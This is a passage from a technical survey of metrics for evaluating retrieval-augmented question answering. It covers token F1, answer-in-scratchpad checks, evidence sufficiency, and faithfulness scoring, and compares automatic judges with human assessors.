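Without an example in the prompt, Vicuna scores higher than LLaMA on exact match but lower on Contains. With one example, exact match agrees with Contains. The example raises MPT-7B's exact match from 3.5 to 28.9 while Contains hardly changes, so nearly all of that rise comes from a change in the form of the answers.

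However, extra words may change or withdraw the answer, and a metric that ignores them can't detect this. The outputs below all contain the whole reference, so each has a token recall of 1 and passes the reference-in-output check.

| Reference | Output | Problem | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | It was 1994, 1995 or 1996 | list of guesses | 0.29 |
| compatible with Mac | not compatible with Mac | negation | 0.86 |
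| 1995 | Possibly 1995, but I am not sure | hedging | 0.25 |
| 1995 | The passages do not say whether he returned in 1995 | no answer given | 0.20 |

F1 is no better at detecting these. The hedge scores 0.25, the same as the Jordan sentence, and the list of guesses scores slightly higher. F1 does fall as a list grows, whereas recall and the reference-in-output check don't drop when a model adds another candidate.

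Whether a hedged answer is correct is partly a policy choice. When the right year is 1995, "possibly 1995" gives the user that year with a warning, and an evaluator may want to count it as correct, half correct or an abstention. The string check counts it as correct even if the evaluator never chose that policy.

Questions that offer a choice are especially easy to pass by accident. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) includes a question that asks which of two films has the older director, *Ethnic Notions* or *Gordon of Ghost City*. The reference answer is *Gordon of Ghost City*. A model that repeats both titles before choosing *Ethnic Notions* still passes the check and gets a token recall of 1. The same can happen with any question that contains its own answer.

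These studies don't establish how often models produce such outputs. The wrong responses in the 2023 sample had an average recall of 0.23, more than twice their average F1, but the researchers analyzed only the correct responses that F1 had missed. Their sample also excluded every question for which the search had failed. Models probably guess or hedge most on those questions, so recall may be less reliable in a complete evaluation than its correlation of 0.60 suggests.

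An evaluator can reduce these errors by asking for a single answer and checking only the extracted final answer instead of the whole output. Yuan and colleagues also match numbers together with their units, looking for "500 km" or "500 kilometers" instead of "500", which could appear in the output for another reason.

Recall also keeps many of F1's false negatives. A correct answer still scores 0 if it uses a synonym or another name for the same thing, or if the reference is wrong, and the Watergate answer has a token recall of only 0.27. If a question asks for some of an artist's songs and the reference lists six, an answer that names two of them is right but has low recall. Scoring these cases correctly requires changing the reference.

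Kamalloo and colleagues tested references written as regular expressions, patterns that can match several spellings at once. They scored seven systems on 444 questions from a 2002 competition. Scoring with the patterns ranked the systems as people did, except for the two InstructGPT set-ups, but underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average. Writing the patterns also takes more work than listing answers.

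### When differences in F1 can be trusted

An average F1 can be far below the share of correct answers and still show which of two systems is better. Suppose that a system answers a share p of the questions correctly, that its correct answers have an average F1 of c, and that its wrong answers have an average F1 of w. Its overall average is then

average F1 = p × c + (1 − p) × w

If two systems have different accuracies, p₁ and p₂, but the same c and w, the difference between their averages is

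difference in F1 = (p₁ − p₂) × (c − w)

As long as correct answers score higher than wrong ones, the more accurate system gets the higher F1, but the gap in F1 is smaller than the gap in accuracy. With the averages from the 2023 sample, c = 0.45 for correct answers and w = 0.10 for wrong ones, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% lowers F1 from 0.380 to 0.345. Because a ten-point drop in accuracy lowers F1 by only 3.5 points, an evaluator needs more questions to distinguish the change from chance.

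The comparison goes wrong when c differs between the systems. Suppose accuracy stays at 80% but the answers get slightly longer, so c falls from 0.45 to 0.40. F1 then falls by 4 points, more than it did when the system got an extra tenth of the questions wrong. When the references are short, one extra word per answer can lower c by this much.

Kamalloo and colleagues' results fit this account. Dividing each system's average F1 by its accuracy roughly measures how much F1 it earned per correct answer. This ratio is between 0.84 and 0.89 for the ten retrieval systems, but for InstructGPT it is 0.67 with examples and 0.39 without. F1 and human judges rank 20 pairs of systems in opposite orders, and 17 of those pairs include one of the InstructGPT set-ups. Among the ten retrieval systems alone, tau rises from 0.37 to about 0.85. The remaining disagreements are small. For example, F1 ranks R2-D2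 just ahead of FiD-KD, another retrieval system, although FiD-KD answered five more questions correctly.

F1 therefore works best when one system is tested under several conditions with the same instructions about the form of the answer. Handa and Azad ran this kind of experiment to measure how much worse a retrieval system does when a user reveals a question bit by bit instead of all at once. They split 750 multi-hop questions into series of clues and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models and eight retrieval settings, one of them without retrieval. In every condition, the model wrote its answer after the marker "Answer:", and the program scored only that text.

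With retrieval, splitting the question lowered F1 by 5.1 points on average when the system searched with everything the user had said so far, and by 7.1 points when it searched with only the latest message. Longer or differently worded answers could have lowered F1 without being less accurate, so Handa and Azad had an LLM judge score three of the models' answers. The judge's scores also fell, across the retrieval methods and both ways of searching.

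This is good evidence that F1 measured a real loss. It supports the comparison between conditions more than the comparison between models, since each model was its own control. The scoring rule also favored the split conversations, because a model could answer after each new clue and the program kept its highest F1. The loss on a first attempt could therefore be larger than the measured loss.

In Patel and Patel's comparison of six memory systems, the form of the answer differs. The last column again divides F1 by the share of accepted answers.

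| System | Accepted by the LLM judge | Average F1 | F1 per accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENGRAM | 77.6% | 21.1 | 0.27 |
| MemOS | 73.0% | 44.2 | 0.61 |
| Mem0 | 64.7% | 42.9 | 0.66 |
| LangMem | 55.3% | 39.2 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI memory | 52.8% | 32.1 | 0.61 |
| Zep | 42.3% | 27.1 | 0.64 |

ENGRAM, Patel and Patel's system, ranks first by the judge's scores and last by F1. They attribute its low F1 to its longer answers. The other five systems have similar F1 per accepted answer, and both scores rank them in the same order, so an evaluator who tested only those five would have no reason to distrust F1.

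Jiang and colleagues ranked another six memory systems on LoCoMo, by F1 and by an LLM judge with three prompts, and concluded that F1 is seriously misaligned with the quality of the answers. Their rankings differ less than that suggests, since only adjacent systems change places. F1 ranks Nemori first and MAGMA second. Two of the judge's prompts reverse them, but the third gives the same order as F1, so this disagreement reflects the choice of judge prompt as much as any fault in F1.

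In the other, more serious swap, SimpleMem has an average F1 of 0.268 and A-MEM only 0.116, yet the judge rates A-MEM much higher under all three prompts. When asked only whether each answer was correct or wrong, it accepted 51% of A-MEM's answers and 30% of SimpleMem's. Jiang and colleagues explain that A-MEM tends to rephrase what it has stored, which lowers its answers' overlap with the reference even when they are right.

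## Checking whether the reference answer is in the scratchpad

A model that says Jordan came back in 1993, when he came back in 1995, may have misread a good passage or never received one. Token F1 and the reference-in-output check can't distinguish these cases because neither uses the scratchpad. The reference-in-scratchpad check uses the scratchpad and doesn't need the model's output, so an evaluator can run it before the model answers.

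### The procedure

1. Save the retrieved text exactly as the model received it, including passage titles. Leave out the instructions, the question, and the agent's own reasoning and queries.
2. Normalize this text and every accepted answer by the same rules.
3. Split both into tokens.
4. In each passage, look for the tokens of an accepted answer as a contiguous run, meaning side by side and in the same order.
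5. Give the question 1 if any accepted answer occurs and 0 otherwise, then average over all questions.

Bala defines answer-in-context in nearly the same way, but searches the passages as one joined text, so "New" at the end of one passage and "York" at the start of the next would count as "New York".

If the reference answer is "1995", scratchpads A and B both pass. If it is "March 1995", only A passes. If it is "March 19, 1995", both fail, although A has the right month and year.

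Matching whole tokens prevents hits inside longer numbers, and leaving out the question prevents hits on questions that contain their own answer.

Normalization can make the check miss an answer that is in the scratchpad or accept one that isn't. SQuAD's rules delete punctuation, so "1993-1995" becomes "19931995", and a token search no longer finds "1995". Replacing punctuation with spaces avoids this. SQuAD's rules also delete articles, so the blood type "A" becomes an empty string. Most programs will find an empty string in any text, so the question always passes.

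### From retrievers to agents

The check comes from research on open-domain question answering, in which a system has to find the answer in a large collection of text. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues compared their retriever, DPR, with BM25, a standard formula for ranking passages by keywords. They defined top-k retrieval accuracy as the share of questions for which the first k passages contain "a span that answers the question". But when they reported results, they counted passages that contain the answer, which is a weaker condition. Scratchpad B meets only this condition, because it contains "1995" but no span that answers the question about Jordan. *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) uses the weaker condition in its definition of the measure, which is the share of questions whose top k passages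 contain at least one accepted answer.

By this measure, DPR found the answer to 78.4% of Natural Questions within 20 passages, compared with 59.1% for BM25. With 100 passages, the figures were 85.4% and 73.7%.

Karpukhin and colleagues also used the string search to build training data. Three of their five datasets lacked usable evidence passages, so for each question they took the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer. If none of the top 100 did, they dropped the question, which left 60,413 of the 78,785 training questions in TriviaQA. Using string matches for both training and evaluation can reward a retriever for the same false matches at both stages.

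Some question-answering systems copy each answer from a passage, so they can't give the right answer unless the passage contains that string. A language model can word the answer differently or use information learned in training, so it can be right even when the string is missing.

*An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* applied the check to ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning, searching and reading the results. On HotpotQA, a single search using the question as the query found a paragraph containing the answer 27.8% of the time. An agent built on Qwen2-7B retrieved the answer 44.3% of the time, but its F1 was 19.5, compared with 27.0 for the same model given the single paragraph. The agent finished 47.9% of its runs in the required format. The researchers stopped a run when the agent broke the format but still counted the documents it had retrieved, so the retrieval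 score includes evidence from runs that never produced a proper answer.

### Retrieved text that never reaches the model

Answer Support Recall and top-k accuracy both search the retrieved set. Bala tested how much this matters when the scratchpad is small, using 500 HotpotQA questions, a 3-billion-parameter model and a limit of 160 language-model tokens, which is room for little more than one 100-word passage. Five ways of packing the retrieved text into that space gave 2,500 results. The correlation between each measure and the F1 of the model's answers is shown below.

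| Measure | Text examined | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer present | Scratchpad | 0.50 |
| Share of needed documents represented | Scratchpad | 0.33 |
| All needed documents found | Retrieved set | 0.32 |
| Share of needed documents found (recall) | Retrieved set | 0.31 |
| Share of tokens from needed documents | Scratchpad | 0.26 |

Answers had an average F1 of 0.596 when the scratchpad contained the reference and 0.123 when it did not.

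Some of this correlation is built in, since F1 is higher when the model writes the same words that the check searches for. But the check adds information beyond document recall. In a larger sample with three random seeds, recall alone explained 8.5% of the variance in F1, and adding the check raised this to 25.7%. The increase was larger on two other multi-hop datasets, at 23 percentage points on MuSiQue and 27 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

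Bala then looked only at the 7,739 results where the search had found every needed document. In 27% of them, the answer string was missing from the scratchpad. When the string was present, exact match was 0.50 and F1 was 0.61. When it was missing, they were 0.11 and 0.20. Document recall was perfect in all of these results, so it can't explain the difference. Bala notes that a minority of the missing answers were in the scratchpad as paraphrases, which a string search can't find, so packing lost the answer in somewhat fewer than 27% of the results.

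The questions whose answers are still in the scratchpad after packing could also be easier for other reasons. Two experiments address this by changing the scratchpad while keeping the questions the same.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Bala replaced one packing method with another that kept text from more of the needed documents. Coverage of those documents rose by 0.054, but the share of scratchpads containing the answer hardly changed (−0.007), and F1 hardly changed either (−0.008, within chance). The answer was usually in a document that both methods kept, and the additional documents supplied linking facts. This fits the claim that F1 depends on whether the scratchpad contains the answer string. It also shows a weakness of F1, because a careful reader needs those linking facts and the model scored no better with them.

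The other experiment used LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens text by deleting individual tokens. Compared with Bala's packing method, it lowered the share of scratchpads containing the answer by 24.3 percentage points and F1 by 0.125. If the missing answers were the only cause, the earlier F1 gap between 0.596 and 0.123 would predict a drop of about 0.243 × 0.473, or 0.115, close to the observed drop. But deleting tokens also damages the sentences around an answer, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the answer string.

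These results come from models of 3 to 32 billion parameters with very tight limits. A system with room for dozens of passages will lose fewer answers in packing. An evaluator can measure the loss directly by running the check on both the retrieved set and the scratchpad. If the reference occurs in the retrieved set for 80% of questions and in the scratchpad for 60%, then packing removed it for 20% of questions.

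### Correct answers without the string

Bala calls the presence of the answer a necessary condition for a model that extracts its answers from the text. Yet exact match was 0.11 when the string was absent, so about one in nine of those answers was exactly right. Bala doesn't break these answers down, but they could arise in at least three ways.

HotpotQA includes yes/no questions, and an encyclopedia passage that supports the answer "yes" seldom contains that word. A model can answer such a question from the evidence, or guess and be right about half the time.

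Paraphrase probably explains fewer cases. If the scratchpad has "2" and the reference is "two", the model gets an exact match only if it happens to write "two".

Memory could explain many of them. *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* tested two models on 500 HotpotQA questions without any documents. Qwen2-7B had an exact match of 10.8% and Llama3-8B had 21.4%. Those figures include lucky guesses on yes/no questions, and Bala's main model was smaller than either. Even so, a rate of 11% is no higher than models of this generation can reach without evidence.

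The same paper has a clearer counterexample in its 2WikiMultiHopQA results. The single retrieved paragraph contained the answer string for 19.0% of the 500 questions, but Llama3-8B got an exact match on 30.6%. It must therefore have correctly answered at least 58 questions whose paragraph lacked the string, or at least 14% of such questions. Without any paragraph, its exact match was already 28.8%.

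The exact reference answer needs to be in the scratchpad only if the system copies its answers from there. For other systems, an evaluator should also run the questions without a scratchpad to see how many the model can still answer.

### Evidence that a string search misses

The scratchpad can fail the check even when a reader could work out the answer from it. In each row below, the text supports the reference answer but doesn't contain it.

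| Cause | Reference | Text in the scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 17 months | Jordan left in October 1993 and came back in March 1995 |
| Yes/no question | yes | Both composers were born in Ohio |
| Synonym | cheap | The rooms are inexpensive |
| Number format | zero | The final score was 3 to 0 |
| Date format | March 19, 1995 | He returned on 19 March 1995 |
| Long answer | Jordan retired and then played baseball | After his retirement, Jordan took up baseball |

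Listing more accepted answers and converting numbers and dates to a common format will fix some of these failures. Neither will help when the answer has to be calculated, because it may not appear in the text in any form.

Yes/no questions are best left out of the check. "Yes" is rare in reference works, but "no" is common in phrases such as "no other player", so a long scratchpad will usually pass when the reference is "no" and fail when it is "yes", whatever evidence it contains. *Distantly-Supervised Evidence Retrieval Enables Question Answering without Evidence Annotation* (Zhao, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) trained a retriever on string matches and excluded HotpotQA's comparison questions because a "yes" or "no" couldn't be used to identify evidence. Anyone who excludes questions should report how many remain.

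For long answers, Bala proposes a graded version of the check. The program slides a window twice as long as the reference over the scratchpad, and the score is the largest share of the reference's tokens found in any window. For example, the reference "John completed the project" has three tokens after normalization, so the window has six. The text "The project was completed by John" scores 1, although it fails the ordinary check.

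On ExpertQA, a dataset with long free-form answers, no scratchpad contained a whole reference, so the ordinary check scored every question 0. The graded version had a correlation of 0.32 with F1. On CovidQA, it raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.56. The graded version still only compares words, so "Sarah completed the project" scores 0.67 against the reference about John, and "John never completed the project" scores 1.

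### The string without the fact

Scratchpad B is a false hit, and Zhao and colleagues give another example. The answer to "Who played in the most world series MLB games" is the New York Yankees. The sentence "New York Yankees is an American professional baseball team" contains that answer but doesn't support it.

Multi-hop questions produce more complicated cases. One HotpotQA question asks which New York county contains the sister school of Guwe Secondary School in Zimbabwe. The annotated evidence links Guwe to Carle Place High School, in Nassau County. The retriever built by Zhao and colleagues instead retrieved passages about the University of Zimbabwe and East Rockaway High School, which is unrelated to Guwe but is also in Nassau County. A model reading those passages could give the right answer, which would pass both the check and exact match.

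In several papers, researchers have measured how often a text that contains the answer does not support it, usually because they wanted to use string matches as training data.

- *TriviaQA* (2017), the paper that introduced the dataset, assumed that a document containing the answer string also answers the question. The assumption held "over 75% of the time", so the false-hit rate was below 25%.
- *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) examined 20 Natural Questions for which at least one of DPR's top three passages contained the answer. In 30% of the cases, the matching passages gave no evidence for it.
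- Zhao and colleagues examined 50 HotpotQA questions for which their retriever had found the answer in passages other than the annotated ones. The evidence was wrong in 34% of them.

The second figure is based on only six questions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 50%. The third applies only to the 35% of retrieved evidence that differed from the annotations. If the rest was sound, about 12% of all the retrieved evidence was wrong. That system had also removed the more obvious false hits by discarding passages from which a second model couldn't extract the right answer.

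Together, these studies suggest that between a tenth and a third of hits were false on these datasets. The rate for another system depends on its search, the length of its scratchpad and how common the answers are, so an evaluator should read a sample of hits before relying on the check.

HotpotQA also shows that retrieved passages can contain the answer without the full evidence. A simple keyword search retrieved passages containing the answer for 60.7% of questions but found both annotated passages for only 35.8%, so at least 24.9% of questions had the answer string without the complete annotated evidence. Some of these hits are still valid. Among the 50 questions that Zhao and colleagues examined, 38% needed only one passage and another 28% had valid evidence that the annotators hadn't marked.

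### Chance hits in long scratchpads

A longer scratchpad gives an answer more chances to appear by accident. If each irrelevant passage has a probability q of containing the string, and the passages are independent, the probability that at least one of k passages contains it is

chance of a hit = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With an invented q of 2%, the chance grows as follows.

| Irrelevant passages | Chance of at least one hit |
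|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

Suppose two systems each find real evidence for half of the questions, and the check detects all of it. One system reads 5 passages per question and the other reads 50. Among the questions without evidence, 10% pass by chance in the first system and 64% in the second, so the overall pass rates are 55% and 82%. The second system scores 27 points higher even though both found evidence for the same share of questions.

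Real passages don't follow the formula exactly. Years, nationalities and small numbers often appear by chance, while a name such as "Andrew Lippa" almost never does. If half of the references have a 4% chance of appearing in each passage and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but 50 passages produce hits for only 44% of the questions instead of 64%. Retrieval can also raise the chance of a hit. A search for Jordan returns passages about basketball in the 1990s, which are much more likely to contain "1995" than passages picked at random. A long list of accepted answers increases the chance too.

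An evaluator can estimate the rate of chance matches by searching each scratchpad for a plausible wrong answer of the same kind, such as "1994" for the year of Jordan's return. If 30% of the scratchpads contain the wrong answer, finding the reference answer in 40% of them is only weak evidence that the search works. This control is especially useful for agents that run dozens of searches and for comparing systems whose scratchpads differ in length.

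### Sufficient evidence

A stricter requirement is that the scratchpad contain enough information to answer the question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) calls evidence sufficient if it contains everything needed to derive a complete answer, including the intermediate facts. A reader may combine passages but may not guess. The *Big Fish* scratchpad that had lost the document on the musical was therefore insufficient.

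Sufficiency depends only on the question and the scratchpad, not on which model reads them. Support also depends on the particular output, so a scratchpad that is sufficient for "1995" doesn't support an output of "1993".

MuSiQue shows how often passages contain the answer string without enough evidence to answer the question. It supplies versions of the same question with and without enough evidence, each with about 20 passages. To make a question unanswerable, MuSiQue removes the answer to one step of the reasoning from every passage. In 1,796 of the 8,000 pairs that Chen and colleagues used, the final answer string was still present in both versions, so the missing fact was an earlier step. A string check can't distinguish the two versions in those pairs. If the string is missing only from the insufficient version in all the other pairs, the check is still useful, because it separates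 78% of all pairs correctly.

In an earlier paper, *Sufficient Context* (2025), Joren, Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge directly whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. They found that many contexts annotated as containing the evidence were insufficient. Chen and colleagues report that wrong answers in that study rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Relevant but incomplete text can therefore be worse than none, because the model answers when it would otherwise have abstained.

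Chen and colleagues observed similar behavior in 12 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. They told each model to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and some refused more than a quarter of those with sufficient evidence.

Their alternative, RINSE, scores the question and passages before the model answers, and needs no reference answer. It adds three scores of equal weight:

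- **Coverage:** how well the passages match each short stretch of the question, to detect a part of the question that they don't address.
- **Answer span:** whether a small question-answering model finds a likely answer in any passage, or prefers "no answer".
- **Combined evidence:** whether the internal state of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, after reading the top five passages together, resembles its state on sufficient evidence.

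RINSE also adjusts the scores for the number of passages, because they tend to rise as the scratchpad grows.

The test was to rank a sufficient set of passages above an insufficient one. Ties counted as half right, so chance is 0.5. In six datasets, the researchers or the datasets' creators had made the evidence insufficient by removing or replacing a passage or changing the question. Another test used 3,149 pairs of real search results in which one retriever had found all the annotated passages and the other had not.

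| Method | Six datasets | Real search results |
|---|---|---|
| RINSE | 0.837 | 0.813 |
| GPT-6 Luna, asked for a yes/no judgment | 0.784 | 0.800 |
| Self-RAG's rating of the most relevant passage | 0.746 | 0.674 |

The comparison with GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, favors RINSE because Luna gave only yes/no labels, which tied on 26–57% of the pairs depending on the dataset, while RINSE's finer scores rarely tie. Some of RINSE's lead also came from features other than sufficiency. On IIRC, one of the six datasets, the sufficient sets of passages were usually larger, so choosing the larger set scored 0.891. RINSE scored 0.926 on IIRC overall, but 0.773 on pairs with equal numbers of passages, where Luna scored 0.774.

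The labels for the real search results are imperfect because, as Zhao and colleagues found, a set that doesn't include every annotated passage may contain other valid evidence. The findings still support the narrower claim that rating each passage's relevance separately misses gaps that reading the passages together can detect.

RINSE is less convincing as a filter. When Chen and colleagues used it to decide whether to call the 12 models, the models answered 51.1% of insufficient cases on average, down from 63.6%, but they also answered fewer of the sufficient cases, 78.3% instead of 86.1%. RINSE's ranking accuracy fell from 0.847 to 0.804 when they added 20 passages from other questions to both sides. An evaluator who has reference answers can instead run the string check, which takes little compute, on every question and have a person or a strong model judge sufficiency on a sample.

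A model may not use the evidence it is given, even when that evidence is sufficient. In *Lost at the End*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 496 questions about images, each with ten passages, and changed only the position of the passage that held the evidence. Accuracy was 45.2% with that passage first, 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it last. When the passage came later, the model more often took its answer from one of the others. For example, when asked who operates Dresden's main station, it named the operator of the Munich subway. The effect was smaller on text questions from Natural Questions, where moving the passage from first to last lowered the accuracy of three models by 5 to 7 points. The reference-in-scratchpad check ignores the order of the passages, so it gives all these arrangements the same score.

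## Checking whether the model's answer is supported by the scratchpad and came from it

To find out whether the retrieved text supports an output, an evaluator has to compare the two directly.

### Matching the output's words

The simplest comparison is the output-in-scratchpad check. A pass shows little, since "1995" occurs in both scratchpads, but a failure is more informative. If the scratchpad doesn't contain the year or person the model named, the model worked the answer out, reworded it or got it from somewhere else, and a person can read those cases to find out which.

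*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* extends the check to whole sentences with a score called K-Precision. The K stands for "knowledge", the paper's word for the evidence.

K-Precision = output tokens found in the scratchpad / all output tokens

The table shows K-Precision and two related scores for the output "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995."

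| Score | Scratchpad A | Scratchpad B |
|---|---|---|
| K-Precision | 5/7 = 0.71 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| K-Precision++, which ignores words from the question | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| K-F1, the token F1 between output and scratchpad | 0.59 | 0.43 |

B's lead in K-Precision disappears without the question's words, because only "returned" and "1995" are left to match.

K-F1 ranks A first only because A is shorter. F1 also counts how much of the scratchpad appears in the output, but a good answer uses only a small part of its evidence. If a scratchpad of s tokens contains all n tokens of an output, K-F1 is 2n/(n + s). A seven-word sentence copied from a 100-word passage therefore gets 0.13. With ten such passages in the scratchpad, the same sentence gets 0.01. A model could raise its score by copying the whole scratchpad.

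The paper tested these scores on 600 responses, 50 from each of four models on each of three datasets. The models received only the passages that annotators had marked as evidence. People judged whether those passages supported each response fully, partially or not at all. After the researchers dropped responses whose passage turned out to be irrelevant, 544 remained. Of these, 85.3% were fully supported, 9% partially and 5.7% not at all. The researchers counted only fully supported responses as faithful and computed each score's Spearman correlation with that label.

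| Score | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.55 |
| K-Precision | 0.50 |
| K-Precision++ | 0.44 |
| Q², which generates questions from the response and answers them from the passage | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.24 |
| K-F1 | −0.10 |

K-Precision did better than the table suggests because, as with the correctness scores, the uneven labels limit how well a finely graded score can do. Here the most it could reach is about 0.61. The labels don't limit a yes-or-no judge like GPT-4 in this way.

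The result may not carry over to long scratchpads, where an unsupported sentence is more likely to find its words by chance.

K-Precision counts matching words, so it also doesn't measure how much of an output is supported. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 averaged 65.5% and Flan-T5 94.0%. This doesn't necessarily mean GPT-3.5 invented a third of its content, because a model that writes full sentences in its own words loses points for every synonym that isn't in the evidence. A reply of "I don't know" usually scores 0 even though it makes no claim that needs support, so evaluators should leave such replies out of the average.

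### What word matching misses

Partially supported responses tended to keep the passage's wording but alter a few details, which makes them hard to detect by counting words. In one such response, GPT-3.5 changed the average cruising speed of dragonflies from the passage's 9.9 mph to 10–15 mph, in a sentence that otherwise followed the passage closely.

The examples below show larger errors that K-Precision misses, and one supported answer that it rejects.

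| Case | Scratchpad | Output | K-Precision | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles | The Rockets beat the Knicks in 1994 | The Knicks beat the Rockets in 1994 | 1.00 | no |
| Mixed-up dates | Scratchpad B | Jordan left the Chicago Bulls in 1995 | 1.00 | no |
| Negation | Jordan did not return in 1994 | Jordan did return in 1994 | 1.00 | no |
| Inference | Jordan left in October 1993 and came back in March 1995 | His absence lasted 17 months | 0.00 | yes |
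| False source | Scratchpad A with "1994" for "1995" | Jordan came back in 1994 | 1.00 | yes |

An output that repeats an error in the source can still deserve a high K-Precision score, because the score measures whether the scratchpad supports the output, and here it does. Detecting the error requires a reference answer or a second source.

### Checking each claim

A stronger method splits the output into claims and tests whether the scratchpad entails each one. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text has to accept the claim, whatever words it uses. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, gave a widely used version of this method:

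1. Give a language model the question and the output, and ask it to turn each sentence into one or more short statements. The model needs the question because an output such as "1995" makes no claim on its own.
2. Give the model the scratchpad and the statements. Ask it to explain briefly whether the scratchpad supports each statement, and then to answer yes or no.
3. Divide the number of supported statements by the total. The paper calls the result faithfulness.

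Suppose the output is "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995, at the age of 32, and won the title that season," which contains three claims. Scratchpad A supports the year of his return but gives neither his age nor the champion, so the score is 1/3. Scratchpad B supports none of the claims and contradicts the last one, so the score is 0. K-Precision reverses this ranking, with 0.31 for A and 0.56 for B.

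Scratchpad A mentions the Chicago Bulls but not the NBA, so a strict judge could reject even the first claim. The prompt should specify how much background knowledge the judge may use.

The score gives every claim the same weight, so an output with nine supported background claims and an unsupported answer gets 0.90. Wallat and colleagues give an example of this problem with citations. A model was asked how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice* and answered three months. It cited documents for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months". An average over its citations would measure support for a title that was already in the question. Evaluators should therefore report a separate support score for the claim that answers the question.

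Programs also differ in what they give the judge. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) implements Ragas by comparing each statement with one document at a time, because the judge can't process all the documents at once. This method can reject valid multi-hop answers, such as the one about the composer of *Big Fish*, because no single document supports the claim.

A program can also count a claim as faithful unless the evidence contradicts it. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, an evaluation library that works this way. Systems with retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while the same kind of system without passages scored 0.978, because there was nothing for its claims to contradict. A support check should count claims that the scratchpad doesn't address as unsupported.

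### Correct but unsupported answers at TREC

People made similar judgments long before anyone used language models for them. In the early 2000s, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran a question-answering track. Systems returned a short answer and a document identifier. The 2001 rules, in NIST's *Common Elements among Tasks*, limited the answer to 50 bytes and required the document to support it.

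Assessors labeled an answer "unsupported" if it was right but the document returned with it did not clearly answer the question. According to NIST's *QA Judgments*, strict scoring counted these answers as wrong and lenient scoring counted them as correct. A system that returned "1995" with scratchpad B as its document would fail under the strict rule and pass under the lenient one. If a system had a lenient accuracy of 70% and a strict accuracy of 60%, 10% of its answers were right but unsupported.

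Under the early rules, assessors also accepted an answer that its document supported even if the document was wrong (NIST, *TREC-9 Track Evaluation*), so "1994" would be accepted with the misprinted scratchpad A. In *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track*, Dang, Lin and Kelly separated answers that were correct according to the whole document collection from those that were only "locally correct". *Overview of the TREC 2007 Question Answering Track* (Dang, Kelly and Lin, 2008) defines a locally correct answer as one that is right according to its supporting document but not according to the collection. The label identifies cases where a system read its document accurately but the document was a bad source.

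From 2002, assessors also judged whether an answer was exact, meaning that the string contained nothing more or less than the answer (Voorhees, *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*). The Jordan sentence would therefore have been inexact. Current systems write much longer outputs, so evaluators have to judge the support for many claims instead of one string.

### How well support checkers agree with people

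Es and colleagues compared their method with human choices on 50 pairs of answers, and it agreed with people on 95% of the pairs. Agreement fell to 72% when they asked the model to score each answer from 0 to 10, and to 54%, close to chance, when they asked it to pick the better answer directly.

These pairs were easy to tell apart, however, because ChatGPT had written one answer from the relevant Wikipedia text and the other without it, and the questions concerned events after its training data ended. An evaluator usually has to find one unsupported detail in an otherwise sound answer, and a score of 95% on this test doesn't show that a checker can do that.

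Smaller models trained to recognize entailment cost less to run. *Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) compared three of them, TRUE, AttrScore and MiniCheck, with human labels on questions about scientific papers, Natural Questions, and summaries of government reports. Accuracy was measured both over all statements and as the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported statements. Both measures fell between 67% and 83%, with one exception. On the summaries, AttrScore judged 76% of all statements correctly, but its average over the two groups was only 52%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Most statements in such a sample are supported, so a checker that accepts nearly everything can appear accurate.

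TREC returned to the subject in 2024 with a track for systems that answer in several sentences and cite passages. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had people and GPT-4o judge whether the first passage cited for each sentence supported it fully, partially or not at all. The human judges and GPT-4o gave the same label to 56% of the 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. They would have agreed on about 34% by chance, given how often each used each label.

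GPT-4o labeled 18% of the pairs "no support", compared with 35% for the human assessors. It sometimes gave partial credit to a passage that only shared the sentence's theme, and it sometimes failed to account for the end of a sentence. On another set of topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase probably came from the label's influence on the assessors.

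The human labels had errors too. Another person judged 537 of the disagreements afresh, and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. Assessors missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage, and some seem to have accepted claims they already knew to be true. The rankings of the 45 systems were still similar under the GPT-4o and human labels, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79.

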